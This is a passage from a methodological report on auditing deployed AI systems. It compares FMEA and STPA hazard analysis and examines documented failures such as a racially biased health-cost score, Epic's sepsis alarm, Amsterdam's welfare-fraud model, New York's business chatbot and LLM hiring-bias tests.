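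| Information lost between agents | Summaries and free-form messages | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Structured messages, extracts from the original source, fewer handoffs |

The column of signals is an improvement for auditors of deployed systems because it suggests what to look for in the logs. But the table has no column for effects, so it doesn't cover who gets hurt. "Conditions drift" could describe a film recommender or a benefits office, and an auditor who copied the row unchanged would be as vague as one who wrote "the model may be biased." For a benefits office, the auditor has to add which conditions changed, which claimants the model now misjudges and what they lose.

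Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that is hard to put in any single row. A maintenance assistant retrieves an old version of a procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

STPA is meant for accidents in which every part worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the method's main manual, includes several examples. In Washington State, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers parked these cars on ferries and switched off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. The cars could not be driven off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear the decks.

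An FMEA of the device could have caught this only if the analyst had thought of boats when listing the ways the device could act when it shouldn't. Leveson and Thomas argue that studying parts separately works only when each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system. They recommend starting with the whole system and whoever or whatever directs each part of it.

In STPA, a *controller* is a person, team or program that directs something else. It sends instructions, called control actions, and receives information back, called feedback. It also relies on a picture of the current situation, and a wrong picture can cause an accident even when the controller follows its rules perfectly. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on landing. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors falsely signalled touchdown, and the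 software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the *losses* that people with a stake in the system want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who directs whom, with arrows down for instructions and arrows up for information.
3. They take each instruction and look for ways in which it could create a hazard. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. An instruction that creates a hazard in one of these ways is an *unsafe control action*.
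4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen. These explanations are *loss scenarios*, and each one leads to a requirement that would prevent it.

### One chain from a hospital ward

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One was a model under development in the Netherlands to predict late-onset sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in preterm infants. The model is meant to alert clinicians before they suspect the illness, so that they can order tests and begin treatment sooner. Clinicians still make the final decision.

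The analysis lists four losses: an infant's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of patient privacy. One hazard listed for the first loss is that the clinician misdiagnoses the infant. A misdiagnosis is strictly an event, while a hazard is a state of the system. "An infant has sepsis and nobody is treating it" would fit the definition better and would also cover cases in which nobody makes a diagnosis.

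The diagram then has to show how the model and the physician are related, which depends on the hospital's rules. Under different rules, the same model with the same accuracy can be part of two different systems that fail in different ways. If the physician is free to ignore an alert, the alert is information, and a tired physician might dismiss a correct one. If the hospital requires the physician to act on it, the alert is an instruction and the model partly directs the physician, who might have to act on a false alert.

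The next step is the physician's order for a blood test. The physician might not order it for an infant who has sepsis, order it for one who doesn't, or order it too late. The question of duration hardly applies to a single test, but it would apply to a course of antibiotics.

A loss scenario explains why the physician might make a mistake. In the one Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe, the physician does not understand the reason for the alert and so orders the wrong test or makes the wrong diagnosis. The infant's sepsis then goes untreated until it causes injury or death. If errors arise this way, they will be more common among staff who are new to the system, and a more accurate model will not remove them. One requirement is therefore that staff can tell what an alert means and which test to order.

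Another possible unsafe action in the same case is for the team preparing the training data to include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these variables could score well on old records by picking up what doctors had already worked out. On the ward, it might then raise the alarm only after a doctor had become suspicious, when the alert would be of little use. Testing accuracy on old records would not reveal this fault, but a diagram that includes the data team gives an analyst a reason to look for it.

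Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that the original steps of STPA needed only a few adaptations for AI. The main one concerns losses, which in traditional safety work are mostly deaths, injuries and damage. For AI, they recommend identifying losses by drawing on published lists of harms, regulations and the people affected. They also point out that arrows for instructions and information poorly represent people who make decisions together, as ward staff often do.

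### Working from public documents

An outside auditor can use STPA without seeing the model. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues analysed the risk scores that American doctors and pharmacists consult before supplying certain drugs. They had no access to the scoring software or its data, so they worked from operating manuals, training documents, legal references and earlier research.

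Jatho and colleagues found a mismatch between the purpose of the scores and what they predict. States adopted the scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the software is designed to reduce the illegal distribution and misuse of prescription drugs. They concluded that achieving the software's goal could worsen addiction and overdose deaths, for instance if patients who lose a prescription turn to street drugs. They note that prescribing fell and overdose deaths rose while states were adopting these programmes. This is weak evidence, because much else about the drug supply changed in the same years, but the mismatch is worth investigating whatever caused the national trend.

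The team for this analysis included five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and a specialist in STPA. Jatho and colleagues say that the results of STPA depend much more on the experts involved than the results of conventional safety analysis do. An audit report should therefore state who took part, and readers should be wary of an analysis of hospital software done without clinicians.

### What each method found in the same system

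The text-to-image study is useful because the researchers applied both methods to the same system at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and use by a filmmaker who needs pictures for a storyboard. They took the data-preparation steps from the public documentation of a model called Parti, and learned about the rest from interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such systems and workshops with 15 artists. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

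| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The contents of the lists are more informative than their equal totals, which mean little because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units and the analysts did not try to list everything. With each method, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, including words that particular social groups use. The system would then have trouble drawing what those words describe, and artists from those groups might stop using it. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

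FMEA worked well for examining a process in detail. At the second stage, for example, it showed that a filter for offensive prompts might miss Arabic written in Latin letters. STPA was better at finding problems between teams, which an FMEA that covers only data and software would miss. For example, the AI ethics staff might deliver their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use, or the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished pictures and so set the wrong limits on the model.

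Leveson and Thomas, the leading proponents of STPA, make a much larger claim for it. They say that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, and cost much less. The text-to-image study only partly supports this claim. In that study, STPA produced some of the same new insights as FMEA, and some others, in about the same number of hours.

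The study is also a weak test of either method. The same person led both analyses, so an idea from one could carry over into the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Above all, nobody knows how many of the 94 items would happen, or how many real failures both lists missed. A fairer comparison would give separate teams the design of a system whose later failures were recorded, and count how many of those failures each team predicted.

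FMEA suits a process whose steps the auditor can list, such as preparing data or handling an application, while STPA suits a service in which several teams, suppliers and programs direct one another. If the auditor has time for only one method and is mainly worried about what happens between departments, STPA is the better choice.

### What practitioners thought

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and her co-authors interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each. The interviewer and participant then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

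Most practitioners liked the structure of these methods. Their own practice varied from project to project and included some free-form brainstorming. They saw FMEA as an orderly version of what they already did, but noticed that it doesn't prompt analysts to think about how people will use the system. They liked that STPA begins with what people stand to lose, but many found its ideas unfamiliar and wanted to see concrete results before trying it.

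Several objections concerned particular steps. One research scientist doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, because the functions are spread throughout the network. Others wondered whose losses an FMEA should count when the company's interests conflict with the public's. Another research scientist said that nobody can estimate the likelihood of many social harms, which might be "10% likely, 90% likely". This is another reason to distrust a risk priority number, because likelihood is one of its three factors and may be close to a guess.

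The greatest obstacle was the companies' own incentives and culture. Product teams get credit for launches, which a hazard analysis can delay. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person.

Rismani and colleagues present these as first impressions, and people cannot tell whether a method works after a few minutes with it. The sample also leaned towards people who already wanted more formal guidance. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, although engineers would have to supply much of the information and make many of the repairs.

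### What happened when Google tried STPA

Google has since provided some of the concrete results that the practitioners wanted, although they concern outages more than social harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot in which two Google engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects and judged that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is the company's own judgement about past incidents, and finding the cause of a known incident is easier than predicting one.

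In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the kind of fault the method can find. A Google program reduced a software service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently used less than its quota. The unsafe control action is cutting a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had put a lot of effort into the rule for calculating the new quota but had paid less attention to the data on current use, which came from several collectors by a complicated route.

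In 2021 that information was wrong for a critical service. The program followed its rule and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. It held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody had set it up to alert anyone that the change was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The rule was doing what its designers intended, so a better rule would not have helped. The same reasoning applies to a hospital or a benefits office where staff can overrule a model but never learn that they need to.

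Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google's analyses take engineer-weeks and have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. They do not report how many of those scenarios were likely or how many outages happened anyway. Google has at least kept using the method. According to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), one of the presenters has spent five years applying STPA, and a related method for investigating accidents, to dozens of critical internal systems.

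STPA can be done on a smaller scale. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme for training staff to use generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months and spent about 50 hours in total. The presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". Learning the method may be a bigger obstacle than the time an analysis takes. In an article on teaching STPA, Google reports that it needs more trained experts before it can use the method more widely.

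### Do methods built for hardware suit AI?

A language model's possible failures are harder to identify from its design than a valve's. A valve has one function and a limited number of ways to fail, and engineers can test a thousand identical valves and count the failures. A language model has no fixed list of functions, it may handle two similar requests differently, and its developers may replace it next month. In an earlier study that Rismani and colleagues cite, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

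Leveson and Thomas accept part of this objection. They argue that software and people do not fail at random the way metal corrodes, so the usual calculations of failure probability do not apply to them. This is a problem for the occurrence score in FMEA, but less so for STPA, which does not use probability and covers software and human operators from the start.

Defenders of both methods usually reply that the analyst does not need to examine the model's internal workings. The text-to-image researchers treated the model as a single component and still found dozens of possible failures in the data, filters and teams around it. I expect analysts could do the same for most deployed systems, whose failures often involve a data supplier or an overworked clerk.

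However, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon could not draw a useful boundary around a model itself, because developers choose its data and structure but do not control what it learns. An auditor cannot use either method to find out why a model gives a particular wrong answer.

Several of the practitioners also asked how anyone could analyse a general-purpose language model with no defined use. This is a serious problem for the company that builds the model, but a smaller one for an auditor of a deployed system, who knows which organisation uses it, on whom and under what rules. The auditor's analysis holds only for that setting. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting the affected parts. An auditor could update the FMEA table or control diagram at the same time.

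Critics also say that STPA is subjective. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is reasonable, but it does not show that two competent teams would produce similar results. Until someone tests this, an auditor should treat a finished analysis as a possibly incomplete list of things to investigate. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon themselves warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

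Both methods also take the system's purpose for granted. Rismani and her co-authors give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An analyst could use FMEA or STPA to make it slightly safer, but neither method would settle whether anyone should automate that task.

### What could happen and how often

Design analysis identifies ways a system could fail. STPA does not estimate how likely these failures are, and the occurrence score in FMEA is only as reliable as the evidence used to set it. Even careful engineers can be badly wrong about frequency. Leveson and Thomas mention an airliner battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

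Stories about past incidents are not enough on their own to calculate how often a system fails, because a rate needs both a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which the system could have failed. Ten reports of a chatbot inventing a refund policy could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. Pan and colleagues therefore use such stories to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them.

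In Barcelona, a control diagram would show that analysts direct the TalentClue search and that no record of their filters reaches a manager. An auditor could conclude from the diagram alone that an analyst might exclude every candidate over 55 without anyone noticing. Finding out whether any analyst did so, and how often, would require a record of the searches.

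## Failures in deployed systems that were traced to their causes

Auditors can compare their list of ways a system could fail with failures that have already been explained. Such explanations are rare because the people who notice a problem usually can't see enough of the system to find its cause. Investigators have learned more than usual about failures in five systems: a hospital risk score, a sepsis alarm, a welfare-fraud model, a city chatbot and the AI agents a drug maker used to write its procedures. The explanations vary widely in quality, and the cause in the welfare case is still unknown.

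### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems offer extra nursing care and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose those patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced a racial gap in one widely used product to the quantity it predicted. At the hospital they studied, patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra care, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

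The researchers worked with the hospital and contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. They had the software's scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, the quantity the software predicted and the patients' medical records.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

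The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would have passed the product. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they scored lower and fewer of them got the extra help.

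To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data by the same method, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. This is strong evidence for the explanation. The study does not settle why less money is spent on Black patients' care. Poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors could all contribute, but the fix is the same whichever matters most.

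The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different from the actual share. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the model predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from past records and does not measure any change in who received care, because in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still planning to put an improved version into use.

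### A sepsis alarm that may have come too late

The design analysis of the Dutch sepsis model for infants raised the possibility that a model could learn from signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Something similar may have happened in hundreds of American hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

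*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays. The study measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below the company's own figure, and missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but calls its definition of sepsis, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

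Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, came closer to explaining the model's low accuracy by looking at when its scores rose. They had the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and the times when clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids or relevant blood tests. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

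| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, flagging patients at random would have done about as well as the model in the bottom row. One explanation is that the model's inputs include things doctors do, such as prescribing antibiotics, so the score rises once a doctor is already worried. But less information is also available about any patient early in a stay, which would make every model worse.

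To separate the difficulty of early prediction from reliance on doctors' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they left out the models' later scores, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The difficulty of early prediction therefore seems to explain much of the fall in Epic's AUROC, and reliance on doctors' actions may explain the rest. Kamran and colleagues only hypothesize that antibiotics play a role. Retraining Epic's model without those inputs would be the decisive test, but the model is proprietary.

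Epic's spokesperson replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. That could be true even if the Michigan results are right, because an alarm that usually flags cases doctors already know about may still help with the occasional patient they have overlooked.

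Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied it during 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The original model, which ran in the background for comparison, did worse at every site.

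This is a real improvement, but it does not show what the original fault was, because Epic changed several things at once. The new version is a different kind of model, predicts sepsis under a different definition, and is trained on each hospital's own records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), its inputs still include whether medication was given, so the improvement did not require removing all information about treatment.

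False alarms also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

### A bias that returned in live use

Officials in Rotterdam admitted to the journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that they had never looked for bias in a welfare-fraud model. Amsterdam tried much harder with Smart Check, a model it developed from 2019 to decide which benefit applications to send to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The journalists used a public records request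 to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it scored real applicants.

City staff trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. To test it for fairness, the city checked whether people from different groups were equally likely to face a needless investigation. The first version failed that test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

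The developers responded by giving less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors, and more weight to those in which Western applicants had. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were then equally likely to be wrongly flagged, which the journalists' own analysis confirmed. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city listed its bias analysis as one of the advantages of the new approach in its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

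In spring 2023 the city began a pilot in which the model and a caseworker assessed the same live applications, nearly 1,600 in all. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. It was also biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists found that parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked.

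The article does not establish why the bias reversed, and several explanations fit. Smart Check learned from people the city had already decided to investigate, who may differ from ordinary applicants. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those in the older records, or the developers may have overcorrected. Chance could have played a part, since a pilot of this size may contain few wrongly flagged people in each group. Caseworker bias does not easily explain the reversal. The caseworkers' own errors fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and women, but the first version learned from investigations by the same city and erred the other way.

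An auditor could narrow down the cause by running the uncorrected model on the pilot applications. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women, the applicants had probably changed. If it still flagged more migrants, the correction would be the more likely cause.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on advice from Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found their choices biased too.

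The sepsis research offers better evidence about live cases that differ from test cases. Epic built its original model on data from three healthcare organisations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital with many such patients could therefore get poor results from a model that had done well elsewhere.

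### Advice that did not follow from its sources

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY questioned it, as any member of the public could, and found that it was telling businesses to break the law. Wilkins, a correspondent for the news site Futurism, describes one answer that cited relevant city information and then concluded that employers may take a share of their workers' tips. The chatbot also told shop owners that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

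These two errors may have different causes. In the answer about tips, the chatbot had the right information and drew a false conclusion from it. In the answer about cash, it may never have found the law, or it may have found it and misread it. A better search system might help if the chatbot never found the law, but not if it misread it. Reporters who could see only the answers could not tell which had happened, but an auditor with a record of the passages the chatbot retrieved could.

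Within days the city put a more prominent warning on the page, telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, but THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. Such a warning is a weak safeguard because it relies on shopkeepers to check each answer against the law, and those who could easily do that would have little need for the chatbot. City officials later improved some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

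The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, had more access than the reporters, including to the responsible agency's internal reports. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors asked the chatbot the same question about business rubbish twice. The chatbot said it had no information the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it answered in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the answers. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those whose first language is not English.

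The agency replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the agency had not divided by the number of questions people asked. When the auditors did so, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Neither calculation distinguishes minor errors, such as a wrong opening time, from serious ones, such as advice to take workers' tips.

In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to close the city's chatbot. StateScoop quotes him as saying it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. This stopped the unlawful advice but did not show what had caused it, so another city building a similar service could learn little from the shutdown.

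### Documents that nobody checked

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the factory of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Michigan that made homeopathic drugs. The inspection led to a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a deficiency in drug manufacturing.

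To comply with FDA rules, Purolea used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, but it did not check the results properly. It also sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

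If that reply is true, the agent left out a legal requirement, nobody compared its output with the regulations, and the company sold drugs that it had not shown it could make reliably. FDA rules make a company's quality unit responsible for approving such documents, but FDA found that Purolea's unit was not overseeing production adequately.

The evidence about the AI agent is weaker than the evidence about the people. It comes mainly from the company, which had an interest in blaming the software. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. A business run this way might have skipped process validation even if it had not used AI.

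Purolea stopped making drugs. FDA told it that if it starts again, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for these purposes. This review is sensible but might not catch the same mistake. A reviewer who reads a procedure line by line could find every line correct and not notice that a step is missing. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the regulations and check that the document covers each requirement.

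### The mechanisms that recur

Five mechanisms explain most of what these investigations found, although some are better established than others. An auditor could use the right-hand column to look for them in another system.

| Mechanism | Where it appeared | What an auditor would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction target | The health score | Predictions come true, but people with the same score differ in what they need |
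| Information that arrives too late to help | Probably Epic's original sepsis model | Accuracy drops when the auditor leaves out everything after staff first acted |
| Live cases unlike the test cases | The sepsis model in different hospitals, possibly Smart Check | Results change from one site or period to another |
| Answers not grounded in sources | The New York chatbot | The cited page does not support the answer, or the answer cites nothing relevant |
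| Human review that exists only on paper | Purolea and, to a lesser extent, the health score | Reviewers change few results, or miss errors that a competent check would catch |

These causes of failure overlap. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports when 153 clinicians said they would have started antibiotics in eight real cases. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patients met a standard definition of sepsis, the same definition that the second version of Epic's model predicts. A model can correctly predict when patients will meet that definition and still have the wrong target, because clinicians would have started treatment earlier.

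Another mechanism is the feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics. The definition of sepsis in the study of Epic's second version counts those orders as signs of a suspected infection, so an alert could help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. The effect was probably limited, because they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. A welfare model could create a stronger loop if investigators looked only at the people it flagged and the city then trained the next version on their findings.

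### Why cases give no failure rate

These five failures came to light because someone had a reason to look, enough access to find something and a way to publish it, so they are not a random sample of failures in deployed AI. Public chatbots are much easier to investigate than software inside a company. The reporters in New York needed only a web browser, while Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital willing to share patient records. Some failures also produce few complaints. A patient whose score is too low for extra care may never learn that there was a score. The list of mechanisms is therefore likely to be incomplete, and the number of cases under each does not show which is most common.

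Complaint counts can be misleading even within one system. The New York chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Only 70 users rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The Comptroller's auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback, while the agency preferred to divide the negative ratings by all the questions, which gives about 2%. Neither figure measures the chatbot's failure rate, because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, and a shopkeeper who believed a false answer about tips would have had no reason to complain.

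Auditors can learn from a case about other systems that share the feature that caused the failure. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms, which measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. An auditor of any similar product therefore has good reason to find out what it predicts before testing how accurately it does so, although the evaluation does not show that all ten algorithms disadvantaged Black patients, or by how much.

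## Controlled tests of the system

A controlled test can show that the system under audit has the same fault as someone else's system, whereas the other system's failure only gives the auditor a reason to suspect it. The auditor changes one input or one part of the system, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a CV-screening tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and that mothers lose interviews as a result. The auditor takes 500 real CVs, copies each one and adds a two-year gap to the copy. If the copies score as well as the originals, the suspicion is probably wrong. If they score lower by the same amount for men and women, the tool penalises gaps regardless of sex. Mothers would still lose out if they have more gaps, but hiding candidates' sex from the tool would not help them. The auditor should write down before the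 test which result would count against the suspicion, because people can make almost any result fit afterwards.

### Applications that differ only in a name

For at least fifty years, social scientists have tested employers and landlords by sending them applications that match in everything except a name or some other sign of race or sex, then comparing the replies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to eight language models.

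They used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use AI to assess applicants, so they built a simple screening tool. In this tool, a language model received the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the interview, and produced a summary and several ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

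Gaebler and colleagues began with a subgroup test, which compares results for real people in different groups. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the group that passed more often depended on the pass mark. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones would not have shown whether the model was biased or one group was better qualified.

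To separate these explanations, they made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They changed the name, title and pronouns and removed details such as a mention of a husband. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black one would have revealed the applicant's sex or race.

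They then checked whether the models could detect the changes by asking them to identify each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, equal ratings might have meant only that a model had not detected the changes in names.

The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, although the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. The applications were otherwise the same, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gaps in ratings.

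Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with other changes. They reworded the instructions four times, left out the interviews, and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia in case the model was matching teachers to the Texas district's diverse pupils. The pattern persisted each time, and also when they told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines. An operator whose main safeguard is a similar instruction should therefore test whether it has any effect.

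A test that changes names detects only the effect of names and whatever else the auditor changes with them. A tool that deletes every name before scoring would pass. But when the researchers deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications, the gaps between groups barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict both traits quite accurately from the remaining text. A tool could therefore pass a paired test and still treat people differently according to their past jobs or the way they speak.

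The models date from early 2024, and other studies of language models have found gaps in the opposite direction. An auditor can reuse the method but should not assume that a current hiring tool favours the same groups.

### Auditing one decision at a time

An average across thousands of invented applicants is little help to a rejected candidate who wants to know whether her own result was fair. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for individual cases. The auditor scores a candidate, resets the features that reveal race, sex or age to the values of the favoured group, and scores the candidate again:

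shift = original score − score after the reset

A negative shift means those features lowered the score. If the reset also moves the candidate across the pass mark, the method flags the decision. One person in Barach's data scored 28.1 and failed, but would have scored 66.3 and passed after the reset. The method needs only two scores per candidate, so an auditor can use it without seeing inside the software.

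Barach did not have access to commercial hiring software. The main test used a simple model trained on US census records, in which earning more than $50,000 stood in for reaching the next stage of hiring. Among 14,653 people, the reset changed 8.0% of decisions. Failures that would have become passes, which matter most to a rejected candidate, made up 0.90%. Reviewers who started with the largest shifts would find half of these by checking 1% of all decisions. To find as many by checking members of disadvantaged groups, they would have to review 32%.

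That saving would be valuable to an employer with few reviewers. The AUROC of 0.963 that Barach reports is less impressive than it looks. It measures how well the size of the shift identifies decisions that the reset changed, but an auditor with both scores already knows which decisions changed.

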